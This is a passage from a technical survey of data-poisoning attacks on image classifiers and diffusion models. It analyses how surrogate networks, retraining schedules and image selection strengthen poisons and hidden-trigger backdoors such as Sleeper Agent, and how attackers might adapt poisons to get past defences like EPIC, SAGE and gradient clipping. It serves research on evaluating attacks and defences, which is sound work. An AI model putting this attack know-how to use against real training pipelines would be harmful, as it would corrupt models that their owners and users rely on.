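where θ_k are the weights at checkpoint k. The image keeps its correct label. Suppose that the attacker gives the airplane images features that the checkpoints associate with dogs. A network that trains on them learns that these features mean "airplane", and it then tends to label ordinary dogs as airplanes.

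Chen and colleagues add two refinements. Feature alignment moves each image's features, as computed by every checkpoint, towards the average features of the wrong class. Variance reduction takes a series of trial steps using randomly chosen checkpoints and corrects each step for the difference between that checkpoint's gradient and the average gradient, so that no single checkpoint has too much influence.

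With a bound of only 2, they trained victims of five architectures on the altered images. A ResNet-18 reaches 94.56% accuracy on clean data. The means here are calculated from the individual results:

| Networks used to alter the images | Mean accuracy over five victim architectures | Accuracy of VGG16 victims |
|---|---|---|
| One trained network (best earlier method) | 45.1% | 52.2% |
| 30 separately trained networks of five architectures | 19.9% | 29.2% |
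| 30 checkpoints of one ResNet-18 | 21.3% | 28.1% |
| 30 checkpoints, with feature alignment | 19.8% | 26.8% |
| 15 checkpoints, with both refinements | 17.5% | 23.7% |

The drop from 45.1% to 17.5% is the improvement over the best earlier method; the damage compared with clean training is much larger. Checkpoints alone account for 24 of the 28 points. They did almost as well as 30 separately trained networks, even though the checkpoints all came from a ResNet-18 and the separate networks included every victim architecture. Adding more checkpoints stopped helping at around 30.

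These results show that one training run can supply a useful ensemble, but they do not show that early stages are especially valuable, because the table has no row for 30 finished ResNet-18s. Tracking victims through training gives somewhat more direct evidence. As networks of two other architectures trained, they misclassified most of the altered images but recognised the images from a competing method about as well as clean ones.

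Adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to fool it, weakens the poisons. When the victim's owner uses it, accuracy recovers from 4.73% to 82.51% at a bound of 8. In *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to make such poisons harder to remove by altering both pixel values and colours and combining diverse pretrained models during crafting. They report that their poisons withstand seven defences better than those of 12 earlier methods.

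### Protecting photographs from diffusion models

Staggered surrogates have also been used to protect personal photographs. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise, and a technique called DreamBooth can fine-tune one on a few photographs of a person so that it produces new pictures of them. To prevent this, people can slightly alter their photographs before publishing them. In this setting, the person who alters the photographs is the attacker and the fine-tuned model is the victim.

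*MetaCloak* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) adapts MetaPoison to this task. It fine-tunes five surrogates on the clean photographs, each for a different number of steps. In each of 4,000 crafting steps, it picks one surrogate, simulates one training update, and changes the photographs to increase the updated surrogate's error in removing noise from them. The surrogate then trains further on the altered photographs, whereas MetaPoison's surrogates train further only on clean data. MetaCloak does not reset its surrogates. Fine-tuning starts from a public model rather than random weights, so the surrogates have fewer possible starting points to cover.

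An ablation compares the contribution of the surrogates with that of simulated image transformations such as blurring and cropping, which the victim also applies. The score is a face detector's average confidence that the generated images contain a face, so lower means better protection:

| Staggered surrogates | Simulated transformations | Face detection score |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.879 |
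| yes | no | 0.787 |
| no | yes | 0.515 |
| yes | yes | 0.432 |

Simulating transformations lowered the score about four times as much as the staggered surrogates did. The smaller effect may not come from staggering alone. The scores in the first row are identical to those of an earlier method that alternates between altering the photographs and training a single surrogate on both clean and altered ones. Replacing that surrogate with MetaCloak's pool therefore changes the number of surrogates and their training data as well as their stages of training.

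Ye, Chen and Wang (2025) later compared eight methods in *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* and found that none was best overall. MetaCloak did best on most measures of image quality at a bound of 16, but SimAC did better at 4.

Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, found that MetaCloak was weaker than some methods that use one frozen network. Their score for faces combines how often the generated images contain a detectable face with how closely that face resembles the person. For ten people and a bound of 12, the score was 0.406 without protection, 0.321 with MetaCloak and 0.172 with PhotoGuard, an older method that uses a frozen network. A new objective, also optimised on a frozen network, lowered it to 0.069. As with gradient matching, a better objective on one network was more effective than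 a pool of networks at staggered stages of training.

MetaCloak protected photographs better than PhotoGuard when the victim's owner first compressed them as JPEG files. MetaCloak's score hardly changed, at 0.338, while PhotoGuard's rose to 0.408, close to the 0.420 for unprotected photographs. This fits the ablation, since the simulated transformations prepare the alterations for this kind of processing. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes a follow-up, MetaCloak-JPEG, that simulates compression directly.

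The victims in the 2026 comparison used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. Liu, Fan and colleagues had already found that MetaCloak was less effective against LoRA than against full fine-tuning, so the comparison may understate how well MetaCloak protects against full fine-tuning.

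## Retraining the surrogate on the poisoned data

A surrogate trained on clean images differs from the victim, which learns from the poisons. The attacker can correct this mismatch by training the surrogate on the poisons too. Souri and colleagues do this several times while crafting the poisons for Sleeper Agent, their hidden-trigger backdoor attack. They argue that without this step the poisons overfit to a clean-trained model.

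### The retraining schedule

In the standard CIFAR-10 version, the attack has a retraining factor (T) of 4 and proceeds as follows:

1. Train a surrogate on clean data for 40 epochs.
2. Among the training images that carry the label the attacker wants, pick the 500 whose loss has the longest gradient with respect to the weights.
3. Give each of the 500 a random alteration within the bound.
4. Add the patch to training images of the class under attack, pair them with the attacker's label, and compute their average gradient.
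5. Take 50 steps of signed Adam to turn the poisons' gradient towards that average.
6. Put the current poisons into the training set, retrain the surrogate on the whole set for 40 epochs, and go back to step 4 with the new weights.
7. After the fourth retraining, take the last 50 steps and stop.

The attacker retrains the surrogate after steps 50, 100, 150 and 200 of 250. The poisons keep their alterations each time, so the attacker refines one set of poisons against five successive versions of the surrogate. The last version is trained on the poisons as they stood at step 200, not on the finished ones.

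The published pseudocode runs for R steps and retrains whenever the step number is a multiple of R/(T + 1) rounded down, except at the last step. With R = 250 and T = 2, it retrains at steps 83, 166 and 249. The text describes two evenly spaced retrainings, so the third is probably a mistake.

Step 2, selecting the images with the largest gradients, improves the attack separately from retraining. An image with a large gradient has more influence on each update, which helps the 500 poisons affect training despite the 49,500 clean images. These tend to be images that the surrogate classifies with little confidence. The attacker selects them once, on the clean surrogate, before any retraining. Selection works much better within the class whose label the attacker wants. When Souri and colleagues selected the images with the largest gradients from all ten classes, the success rate was 41.90% with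 a budget of 1% and 66.51% with 3%, even with four retrainings.

MetaPoison's surrogates keep only the updates they make on clean data, whereas a Sleeper Agent surrogate keeps the roughly 15,600 updates it makes on poisoned data in each retraining. But the attacker uses a Sleeper Agent surrogate only after it has finished training, so it does not represent the early stages of training.

The paper does not specify whether each retraining starts from new random weights. Its list of settings gives 40 epochs for training and retraining, and describes only the victim as "re-initialized". If the surrogate continues from its current weights, it has trained for 200 epochs by the end, 160 of them on four successive versions of the poisons. If it restarts from new random weights each time, it resembles a real victim more closely, and the attacker gets five random starts instead of one.

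In that second case, some of the benefit of retraining might come from the new random starts rather than the poisoned data. Retraining the surrogate on clean data at the same four points would settle this. The closest available comparison is an ensemble of four clean-trained surrogates, which also gives the attacker several random starts. It reached 74.81%, compared with 85.27% for one surrogate retrained four times. The difference of 10 percentage points is about 1.5 standard errors, so it is only weak evidence that training on the poisons itself helps.

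### How much retraining adds

Souri and colleagues tested retraining and image selection separately and together on ResNet-18, with a budget of 1% and a bound of 16. Standard errors are in brackets:

| | Images chosen at random | Images with the longest gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 33.95% (4.57) | 63.49% (6.13) |
| Retraining | 59.42% (5.78) | 85.27% (5.90) |

Retraining added 25 points with random images and 22 points with selected ones. If the runs are independent, these gains are about 3.5 and 2.6 standard errors above zero, and their precision-weighted average is 24 points, with a standard error of 5.6. This is strong evidence that retraining helps against victims with the surrogate's architecture. Selection added slightly more, 30 points without retraining and 26 with it. Neither technique seems to depend on the other, although the experiment is too small to rule out a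 moderate interaction.

All four versions put the patch at random positions in the images. With the patch fixed in the bottom-right corner and without the other two techniques, the attack reached only 19.25%.

The 22-point gain from retraining helped the attacker at least as much as doubling the number of poisons or loosening the bound by a third. With selected images and retraining, 250 poisons reached 72.48%, while 500 poisons without retraining reached 63.49%. The full attack with a bound of 12 reached 63.31%, about the same as the attack without retraining at a bound of 16.

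The effect of the number of retrainings is harder to judge. Success rates were 63.5% with no retraining, 70.7% with two retrainings, 85.3% with four and 86.5% with eight. If the standard errors are all around 6 points, the difference between any two rates has a standard error of about 8.5 points. The rise from none to four is real, but it is unclear whether most of it comes after the second retraining. The apparent plateau after four is just as uncertain, since the change from four to eight could be anywhere from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 18. Souri and colleagues chose four because more retraining took a lot of computation and brought no considerable improvement.

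The total number of crafting steps also stayed at 250, so an attacker who retrains eight times has only about 27 steps between retrainings. Eight retrainings with 50 steps after each might do better, and would be a fairer test of whether retraining stops helping.

#### Retraining several surrogates

Ensembles of ResNet-18 copies gain from retraining too:

| Surrogates (S) | No retraining | Four retrainings | Gain (points) |
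|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.49% (6.13) | 85.27% (5.90) | 21.8 |
| 2 | 64.70% (5.65) | 87.40% (6.23) | 22.7 |
| 4 | 74.81% (4.10) | 88.45% (6.00) | 13.6 |

The gains from retraining are more than 2.5 standard errors with one or two surrogates and just under 2 with four. With retraining, going from one surrogate to four raised the success rate by only 3 points, less than half a standard error, compared with 11 points without it.

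Retraining and extra copies of the surrogate may partly solve the same problem, by keeping the poisons from depending on one set of weights. There is also less room for improvement above 85%, and some of the remaining failures may depend on the classes rather than the surrogates. Souri and colleagues repeated the single-surrogate attack 24 times, each time with a new pair of classes and a new random patch. The mean success rate was 82.05% with a standard error of 5.80, which implies a standard deviation of about 28 points across individual runs. With that mean and spread, most runs must have come close to complete success while a few did badly. If the bad runs come from class pairs that are hard to attack on any network, more copies of the surrogate won't improve them.

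#### ImageNet

On ImageNet, the attacker started from a public pretrained ResNet-18, altered 0.05% of the training images and retrained the surrogate twice, for 80 epochs each time. Retraining doubled the attack's success rate from 22.00% (standard error 5.65) to 44.00% (6.73).

The gain is again 2.5 standard errors, but the 44% is an average over only four runs, each with its own pair of classes. If the 22% also comes from four runs, the standard errors are rough estimates, and a 95% interval for the gain that allows for this is about 0 to 44 points. Fowl and Geiping, in *data poisoning*, a code framework for such attacks, call 10 to 20 repeated setups "probably the absolute minimum". The ImageNet result is more believable because it agrees with the CIFAR-10 results in direction and size.

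#### Attacks run without retraining

A researcher can easily test a defence against a weaker attack than the one in the Sleeper Agent paper. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks and defences, includes Sleeper Agent, but its default settings turn retraining off and choose the images to poison at random. In the paper's CIFAR-10 ablation, attack success with that combination was 34% instead of 85%. If a user turns retraining on and changes nothing else, the surrogate is retrained once for one epoch, instead of four times for 40 epochs each as in the paper. The default perturbation bound is looser than the paper's, though, at about 25/255 instead of 16/255.

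To judge such a test, a reader therefore needs to know which attack the researchers used, how many times they retrained the surrogate, how long each retraining lasted, and how they chose the images.

### Whether the alternation settles

Retraining turns the attack into an alternation. Write θ_k for the surrogate's weights after k retrainings and 𝓑 for the gradient-matching loss. Then

$$\Delta_{k+1}\approx\arg\min_{\Delta}\ \mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta_k),\qquad \theta_{k+1}=\theta(\Delta_{k+1})$$

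The attacker alternates between choosing the best poisons for the current network and training the best network on those poisons, a process game theorists call alternating best responses. It isn't guaranteed to converge, but if it does, the final poisons are the best choice against a network trained on them.

Suppose that a poison can work through two patterns, A and B, and that the attacker has to divide a fixed amount of alteration between them. Suppose also that the more of a pattern a network has trained on, the less it responds to more of the same. If a share r of the last poison was pattern A, each unit of A is now worth 1 − r and each unit of B is worth r. A new poison with a share q of pattern A has the strength

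$$q(1-r)+(1-q)\,r$$

Suppose the first poison is all A. After retraining, A has a strength of 0 and B has a strength of 1, so the best response is all B. After the next retraining, the best response is all A again, and the poison alternates forever. Whenever the attacker stops, the finished poison has a strength of 0 against a network trained on it. An even split would have had a strength of 0.5, with both patterns equally strong.

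Smaller moves nearly solve the problem. Suppose the attacker shifts only 20 percentage points towards the best response after each retraining. The share of A goes from 100% to 80%, 60% and 40%, and then alternates between 60% and 40%. The strength at either point is 0.48, almost as good as the even split. If the moves also shrink over time, the share can settle at a single value.

Sleeper Agent resembles this cautious version, since the attacker takes 50 steps from the existing poisons instead of starting again. The steps may also shrink. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the default step size drops to a tenth after 100 rounds of crafting, and again after 150 and 200. If the CIFAR-10 experiments used a similar schedule, the third and fourth retrainings came when the steps were too small to change the poisons much. The attacker would also have taken 50 full-size steps after the first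 retraining with four retrainings (T = 4), but only 17 with two (T = 2). The schedule might therefore explain why two retrainings did less well than four, and why eight did no better, even if alternating between crafting and retraining had not converged.

Even poisons that have settled may not be the best available. At each step of the alternation, the attacker chooses a new poison as if the network were fixed, ignoring how the poison will change it. Suppose pattern A starts out three times as valuable, so that a unit of A is worth 3(1 − r) and a unit of B is still worth r. The two are equally valuable when A's share r is 75%, and the alternation can settle there with a strength of 0.75. An attacker who planned for the network's response would choose an even split, with a strength of 1. Solving the bilevel problem requires this planning, which retraining only approximates.

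Alternating between training a network and altering its training images behaves differently depending on what each step optimises. *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker makes error-minimising poisons, which lower a model's overall accuracy, by training the network for some steps, altering the images for some steps, and repeating. Both kinds of step are meant to lower the same training loss. As long as each does, the loss cannot return to an earlier value, so the process cannot cycle. In Anti-DreamBooth, a method for protecting photographs from diffusion models, the alterations raise the loss that training lowers, so cycles are a natural risk. Sleeper Agent falls between these cases because the victim's training loss and the attacker's loss are different quantities that sometimes conflict.

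The two-pattern example also leaves out a possible benefit of retraining. In step 4, patched images that still get their correct label add more to the average gradient than those that already get the attacker's label with confidence, because the latter have a small loss. Unlike a clean surrogate, a retrained one reflects the effect of the current poisons, so the next 50 steps concentrate on the images for which the attack is still failing.

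Souri and colleagues report that selection and retraining give significantly better estimates of the attacker's gradient during a victim's training. That agrees with their explanation, but it doesn't show whether the poisons converge as crafting and retraining alternate. One could test this by recording how far the pixels move after each retraining and training new victims on the poisons saved at every stage. The movements should shrink, even at a constant step size, if the poisons converge, and earlier patterns should return if they cycle.

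### Retraining and unfamiliar architectures

All the gains so far are on victims with the same architecture as the surrogate. They show that poisons crafted with retraining carry over to new random seeds, but not whether they carry over to other architectures, which matters if the attacker has guessed the victim's architecture wrong. Either answer is plausible.

Retraining the surrogate may make the poisons more effective against any victim. Victims of every architecture learn from the poisons, so a surrogate trained on them resembles a victim more closely than one that wasn't. Alternatively, retraining may fit the poisons more closely to one architecture. A ResNet-18 responds to the poisons in its own way, and the attacker corrects for that response four times. Those corrections might not help against a VGG11, and could even weaken the attack.

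The black-box experiments by Souri and colleagues cannot distinguish between these. They tested one retrained ResNet-18, which reached about 30% on the two unfamiliar architectures, and several mixed ensembles without retraining. They did not report results for a single ResNet-18 without retraining or for a mixed ensemble with retraining.

Testing how well the poisons crafted without retraining transfer to MobileNet-V2 and VGG11 would take little work, because the poisons already exist and only the victims need to be trained. These poisons reached 63.49% on ResNet-18. If retraining adds the same 22 points on every architecture, they should reach only about 9% on the two unfamiliar ones. If it multiplies the success rate by the same factor everywhere, they should reach about 23%. A result clearly above 30% would mean that retraining makes transfer worse.

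The second missing result, how much retraining helps mixed ensembles against an architecture they do not contain, matters more for judging how strong a black-box attack can be. Without retraining, ensembles that left out the victim's architecture averaged 53.6%. Retraining added 14 points to four copies of ResNet-18 and 22 points to one. If mixed ensembles gained as much on an architecture they do not contain, they would reach between 67% and 75%, close to the 73.7% of unretrained ensembles that did contain it. Extra computation could then replace most of the apparent benefit of knowing the architecture. If retraining instead makes poisons more specific to the surrogates' architectures, 53.6% may already be near this method's limit on unseen architectures.

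Retraining could harm transfer from a single ResNet-18 and still help transfer from a mixed ensemble. With two architectures, a correction that suits only one of them does little to reduce the average loss, so the attacker has less opportunity to overfit to either.

Some indirect evidence comes from a method that replaces retraining with a search for unfavourable weights. He and colleagues consider ensembles with repeated new starts too expensive, and unable to cover all the networks that training on the poisons might produce. Their attack instead takes one surrogate with weights θ and shifts the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that hurts the attacker most:

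$$\hat v=\rho\,\frac{a}{\|a\|},\qquad a=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$$

They then align the poisons' gradient at θ with the gradient of the attacker's loss at the shifted weights θ + v̂. The aim is for the poisons to work even on the worst network in the neighbourhood, so that they are likely to work on the unseen victim too.

He and colleagues acknowledge that the search, which covers only one architecture, does not explicitly account for others. They still report that it improves the attack when the victim's architecture differs from the surrogate's, so protecting poisons against changes in one network's weights can help on networks of another design. This makes it more plausible that retraining would help too, since it also exposes the poisons to changed weights. But retraining involves 40 epochs of training on the poisons rather than a short shift of the weights in the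 worst direction, and only retraining could make the poisons specific to how one architecture learns.

A direct test would make poisons with T = 0 and T = 4 on the same mixed ensemble, exclude the victim's architecture from that ensemble, and use the same class pairs for both versions. It would need to be larger than the existing experiments. With a standard deviation of 28 points between runs, about 100 runs of each version would reduce the standard error of the difference to 4 points, enough to detect a gain or loss of 10. Using the same class pairs should reduce the number of runs needed, because much of the variation comes from the classes.

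## Victims trained with a defence

Most victims described so far were trained without a defence. Researchers usually test a defence by making poisons on an ordinary surrogate, training some victims normally and others with the defence, and comparing the attack's success rates. If the attack does worse on the defended victims, they conclude that the defence is robust. This is a static test, because nobody adapts the attack to the defence.

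The conclusion does not follow. A defence that changes how the victim trains also makes the victim less like the surrogate, and poisons lose strength on unfamiliar networks even when nobody defends them. Write ∅ for a network trained normally and D for one trained with the defence. As before, p(A→B) is the success rate of poisons made on A against victims of type B. The fall in a static test then has two parts:

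$$p(\varnothing\to\varnothing)-p(\varnothing\to D)=\underbrace{\big[p(\varnothing\to\varnothing)-p(D\to D)\big]}_{\text{D makes networks harder to poison}}+\underbrace{\big[p(D\to D)-p(\varnothing\to D)\big]}_{\text{the surrogate lacks D}}$$

An attacker who finds out about the defence can train the surrogate with it and recover any effectiveness the attack lost by using an undefended surrogate. The owner is then protected only by the added difficulty of poisoning a defended network.

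A static test, in which the attacker does not adapt to the defence, can make a defence look stronger than it is. Random cropping and flipping cut the success of the *Witches' Brew* poisons by two thirds, but Geiping and colleagues found that the attacker can recover most of that loss by simulating them during crafting.

The length of training can affect an attack's success as much as some defences do. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, trained undefended ResNet-18 victims on 100 published sets of gradient-matching poisons. The attack succeeded 25% of the time after 40 epochs of training and 45% after 200, a difference of about three standard errors. A researcher who shortens training because a defence is slow therefore weakens the attack, regardless of any effect the defence has.

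### Sleeper Agent against defended victims

Souri and colleagues tested their hidden-trigger backdoor on ResNet-18 victims with a range of defences. They state that they made the poisons as usual when testing filters, and they describe no change to the attack for the other defences. Standard errors are in brackets where the paper gives them:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
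|---|---|---|
| None | 85.27% (5.90) | 92.31% |
| Mixup | 69.75% (10.77) | 91.32% |
| Adversarial training | 52.83% | 88.63% |
| Spectral signatures | 37.17% (10.10) | 89.94% |
| Activation clustering | 15.17% (5.38) | 72.38% |
| Differentially private training | 13.14% (4.49) | 70.00% |

Spectral signatures and activation clustering are filtering defences. They discard images with unusual features or activations in a network trained on the poisoned data, then train a second network on the rest. Differentially private training limits the length of the gradients and adds noise to them, so no single image has much influence on the weights.

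Mixup lowered the attack's success by only 1.3 standard errors, so it may not have weakened the attack at all. Adversarial training lowered success by 32 percentage points and spectral signatures by 48. The same attack lost about 43 points on undefended MobileNet-V2 and VGG11 victims because the attacker had used a ResNet-18 surrogate. A mismatch effect of that size would be enough to explain the whole fall with adversarial training and most of the fall with spectral signatures. The comparison does not show that mismatch was the cause, since a defended ResNet-18 may resemble an ordinary one more closely than a VGG11 does.

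An adaptive version of Sleeper Agent might do better than the 52.83% reported against adversarial training. Souri and colleagues altered images by up to 4 steps per pixel during training, while the poisons could change by up to 16. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) found in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* that a poisoner can overcome adversarial training that uses small alterations by adding similar alterations while crafting. This helped only when the training alterations were smaller than the poisons' bound, as they were here.

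Activation clustering and differentially private training lowered poisoning success by 70 points or more, which is more than a mismatch like the one between architectures would explain. But they also lowered the victim's accuracy by 20 to 22 points, and a network that learned less from its training data in general may also have learned less from the poisons.

A static test is more informative when the attack succeeds, because an attacker who knew about the defence could do at least as well by using the same poisons. If the static attack fails, an adaptive one might still succeed. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which tries to make a network unlearn suspicious examples, failed a static test. After 20 epochs of unlearning, accuracy had dropped to 64.55%, yet the backdoor still worked on 59.51% of patched images.

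### Matching the victim's gradient noise

*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) gives one explanation of how differentially private training might protect a network from poisons. Hong and colleagues trained small models on pictures of clothing, some with visible alterations, and found that the poisons' gradients were longer than clean images' gradients and pointed in different directions. They proposed clipping long gradients and adding noise to obscure their direction, even at settings too weak to give meaningful privacy.

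Sleeper Agent may be particularly vulnerable to gradient clipping because it chooses to poison the images with the largest gradients. If the model's owner clips each image's gradient separately, those images lose much of their extra influence on training. An attacker who expected clipping could choose images differently, but Souri and colleagues did not test that.

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues adapted their attack to the noise. They fixed the clipping level, varied the amount of noise in the victim's training, and compared poisons from the ordinary procedure with poisons from an adapted one. In the adapted procedure, the attacker applied the same clipping and noise to the poisons' gradient, drawing new noise each time the procedure computed the matching loss 𝓑. They call the result a good baseline counter-attack, though they show it only as a curve. They also report that the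 owner must give up more than 20 points of accuracy to push the attack's success below 15%.

Matching the noise makes the attacker's task harder. Suppose that brightening a pixel would lower 𝓑 by 0.01, and that the noise typically shifts the attacker's estimate of this change by 0.1 in either direction. A step based on one draw of the noise moves the pixel the right way only about 54% of the time. Averaging 100 draws reduces the typical error to 0.01 and raises the success rate of each step to 84%. Geiping and colleagues describe their strategy of redrawing the noise as naive, and an attacker who averages more draws might do better.

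Attacks that need no surrogate provide another check on the defence, because a mismatch with the victim cannot weaken their poisons. One such attack stamps a visible patch onto training images. Geiping and colleagues tested it in their 2021 defence paper, with a budget of 5%. When they trained with clipping and noise, the success of a random checkerboard patch fell from 70% to 50%, but that of a small logo rose from 80% to 94%. The defended networks were about 69% accurate, close to the 70% in the Sleeper Agent test, where success fell to 13%.

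This contrast is weak evidence that the noise works partly by disrupting the match between surrogate and victim. The contrast could also arise because a visible patch on 5% of the images is a much stronger signal than a faint alteration to 1% of them.

### Training the surrogate with the defence

The same 2021 paper contains the most thorough adaptive tests of the works discussed here. Its defence applies the idea of adversarial training to poisons. For each batch of training images, the defended network goes through these steps:

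1. Split the batch at random into temporary poisons and temporary targets. In the tests against targeted attacks, each image has a 75% chance of becoming a poison.
2. Choose a wrong label for the targets, namely the most common label among the poisons.
3. Alter the poisons for five steps with a known attack, such as gradient matching, so that training on them would push the targets towards the wrong label.
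4. Put all the images back together with their correct labels and update the network on them.

Every training batch contains new poisons, along with correctly labelled copies of the images they are meant to affect. The defender needs far fewer steps than an attacker because they can compute the poisons on the network's actual weights, while the attacker has to use a surrogate.

To attack this defence, Geiping and colleagues train the surrogate on clean data with the same defence and hyperparameters as the victim, then craft poisons on it. They do this because the defence changes the network's features considerably, so gradients from an undefended network could be a poor guide. They do not report a success rate for poisons crafted on an undefended surrogate, so how much the matched training helps is unknown.

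They ran most of the tests on 20 random cases, using ResNet-18 networks and CIFAR-10:

| Attack | What the victim trains | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Everything, from scratch | 90% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | Everything, from scratch | 64% | 11% |
| Visible patch | Everything, from scratch | 87% | 13% |
| Bullseye polytope | All layers, from a known network | 75% | 0% |
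| Bullseye polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 10% |
| Feature collision | Last layer only | 100% | 15% |

The most relevant result is in the first row, where the attacker had a defended surrogate but still failed in all 20 cases. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 0% to about 17%, far below the 90% without the defence. Yang and colleagues found that the defence lowers accuracy from 92.48% to 87.97%.

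For the static MetaPoison test, Geiping and colleagues downloaded poisons that the attack's inventors had already made, so the fall from 64% to 11% may include a loss from mismatch. The visible patch needs no surrogate, so mismatch cannot explain its fall. In the last three rows, the attacker knows the exact weights of the defended network that the victim starts from, so the feature extractor is not a surrogate when the owner trains only the last layer. The defence still worked well in these cases, so mismatch probably does not explain most of its success.

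When the owner trained only the last layer, random noise in the training images protected the victim far less than the defence's deliberately computed poisons. The bullseye polytope attack succeeded 90% of the time with random noise, compared with 10% with the defence.

The defender also has a mismatch problem, since the attacks simulated in training may differ from the real one. Training with random checkerboard patches reduced the success of a checkerboard patch from 70% to 30%, but the success of the logo only from 80% to 66%. Training with patches cut from other training images reduced both to about 26%. The defence carried over more easily with hidden alterations and a frozen extractor. A network trained only against gradient matching also resisted three other attacks, which succeeded between 3% and 16% of the time.

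The gradient-matching attack was adaptive but not the strongest available. The attacker used a single surrogate and a single starting point for the alterations, whereas the original attack tried eight starting points and kept the best. Geiping and colleagues mention their limited computing resources and say that restarts appear to help only slightly. They also did not use an ensemble of defended surrogates or retrain the surrogate on the poisoned data. Retraining raised Sleeper Agent's success by 22 points on undefended victims, so the evidence is incomplete without a test that includes it.

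### When useful gradients are hidden

Even a carefully adapted attack can fail for reasons that have little to do with the victim's robustness. Geiping and colleagues also tried running the defence during crafting, so that it made alterations while the attacker computed the poisons. This made the poisons too hard to optimise. They attribute the failure to gradient masking, in which the attacker's gradients no longer indicate how to improve the attack, even though a better one may exist.

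Masking can make p(D→D) lower than p(∅→D). In the formula above, the part of the fall due to the surrogate would then be negative, and the defence would seem to make networks harder to poison than it really does. An attacker can use whichever poisons work better, so a tester should report the higher of the two rates:

$$\max\big\{p(\varnothing\to D),\;p(D\to D)\big\}$$

Even this is only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because someone may later find a better way to craft the poisons.

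Simulating the victim's defence while crafting poisons helps the attacker with some defences and hurts with others. Simulating cropping and flipping helped a great deal, as did simulating matched noise and, in some cases, the alterations used in adversarial training. Running the 2021 defence during crafting weakened the attack, which worked better when the attacker trained the surrogate with the defence and then switched it off for crafting. Evaluators who test only one kind of adaptation may pick the wrong one.

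A tester can spot some signs of masking without knowing the best attack. If the matching loss 𝓑 barely falls on the defended surrogate, the poisons have failed before reaching any victim, and the problem may be the optimisation. The tester can also loosen the bound ε step by step. With no bound, a poison could become a copy of the target image with the attacker's label, and enough copies should fool almost any network that fits its training data. If gradient matching still fails without a bound, its failure at a bound of 16 is weak evidence that the defence works.

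In the 2021 paper's feature plots, bullseye polytope moved the poisons' features onto those of the target on ordinary networks. On defended networks, the poisons no longer gathered around the target, and the network assigned the target's correct label to those that came close. The plots don't show whether a collision was impossible within the bound on alterations or the attack failed to find an alteration that would produce one.

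### Defences tested on ready-made poisons

Some defence papers discuss adaptive attacks without running them. Yang and colleagues propose EPIC, a defence based on their observation that only some poisons make an attack succeed. In one case of training from scratch, about 8% of 500 gradient-matching poisons were responsible for the attack's success. These poisons start as different images and approach the target's gradient along different paths, so their gradients become unlike those of other images in their class, and unlike each other. Every few epochs, EPIC groups the images in each class by gradient and drops any image left in a group of its own.

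In tests with 200 epochs of training, EPIC cut the success of gradient matching from 45% to 1% and that of Sleeper Agent from 78.54% to 11.55%. Accuracy fell by about 5 and 6 points, respectively. Yang and colleagues assume a worst-case attacker who knows the architecture, the training procedure and the defence. But they tested gradient matching with 100 public sets of poisons from the attack's authors, and they describe no adaptation of Sleeper Agent to EPIC. The attacker in their experiments is therefore much weaker than the one they assume.

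Yang and colleagues argue that adapting an attack to EPIC would be difficult. To survive the defence, effective poisons would have to form groups with similar gradients throughout training. They think optimising for this would take too much computation and would be likely to weaken the attack. They also argue that starting from similar images would not be enough, but leave a more careful choice of images to future work. The argument is reasonable, since the extra requirement must hinder the attacker somewhat. But without an experiment, nobody knows whether an adaptive attack would raise success from 1% to 5% or to 40%. Staggered surrogates already let an attacker measure gradients at many stages of training, which would give such an attack a starting point.

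In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested EPIC on gradient-matching poisons with a bound of 8. The attack's success rate fell from 75% to 10%, but EPIC removed about 19,400 of the 50,000 training images, including only 58 of the 500 poisons. Removing the same number of images at random would have removed about 194 poisons.

Yang and colleagues would expect this to be enough if the 58 included most of the few poisons that matter. Alternatively, losing 39% of the training set may have changed the victim so much that the poisons no longer worked on it. Randomly deleting the same number of images would help to distinguish these explanations. In the earlier small ImageNet test, randomly deleting half the victim's data left the attack fully successful in five runs, but this result may not carry over to CIFAR-10.

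With SAGE, a new defence, the owner starts with a few images that an expert has checked, by default 20 clean ones and two poisons. A separate network, trained on CIFAR-100, measures how similar every other image is to these, and the owner discards images that resemble the known poisons more than the clean images. Against gradient matching, this removed at least 480 of the 500 poisons and cut the attack's success rate from between 75% and 100% to 5% or less.

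For the targeted attacks, Han and colleagues followed the settings of the 2020 benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues. The gradient-matching attacker knows the victim's architecture and training procedure but not its weights. For the backdoors, they used each attack's published code with its default settings. These choices make the results easy to compare with earlier work, but Han and colleagues did not adapt the attacks to SAGE.

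Han and colleagues consider how an attacker might adapt, by making poisons less similar to the verified poisons or more similar to the verified clean images. They argue that the setting makes this harder, partly because the network that measures similarity is trained on a separate dataset. But an attacker could train a similar network on CIFAR-100, which is public, and training theirs took Han and colleagues only about 30 minutes. The attacker's network would be a surrogate for the filter rather than for the victim, and how well poisons would transfer between two such filters is an open question.

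The same approach applies to filters in general. Geiping and colleagues, citing earlier work, point out that an attacker can craft poisons that score low on whatever measure of abnormality a filter uses. For a filter, a surrogate "trained with the defence" therefore means that the attacker also tries to keep the poisons from being discarded. Combining filters might make this harder, because an attacker would want poisons with similar gradients to get past EPIC but dissimilar features to get past SAGE.

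### A comparison that would separate the causes

To tell a robust defence from a mismatched surrogate, a researcher could make four sets of poisons for each target:

| | Surrogate trained without D | Surrogate trained with D |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's architecture | The usual static test | The attacker knows the defence and the architecture |
| Another architecture | The attacker knows neither | The attacker knows only the defence |

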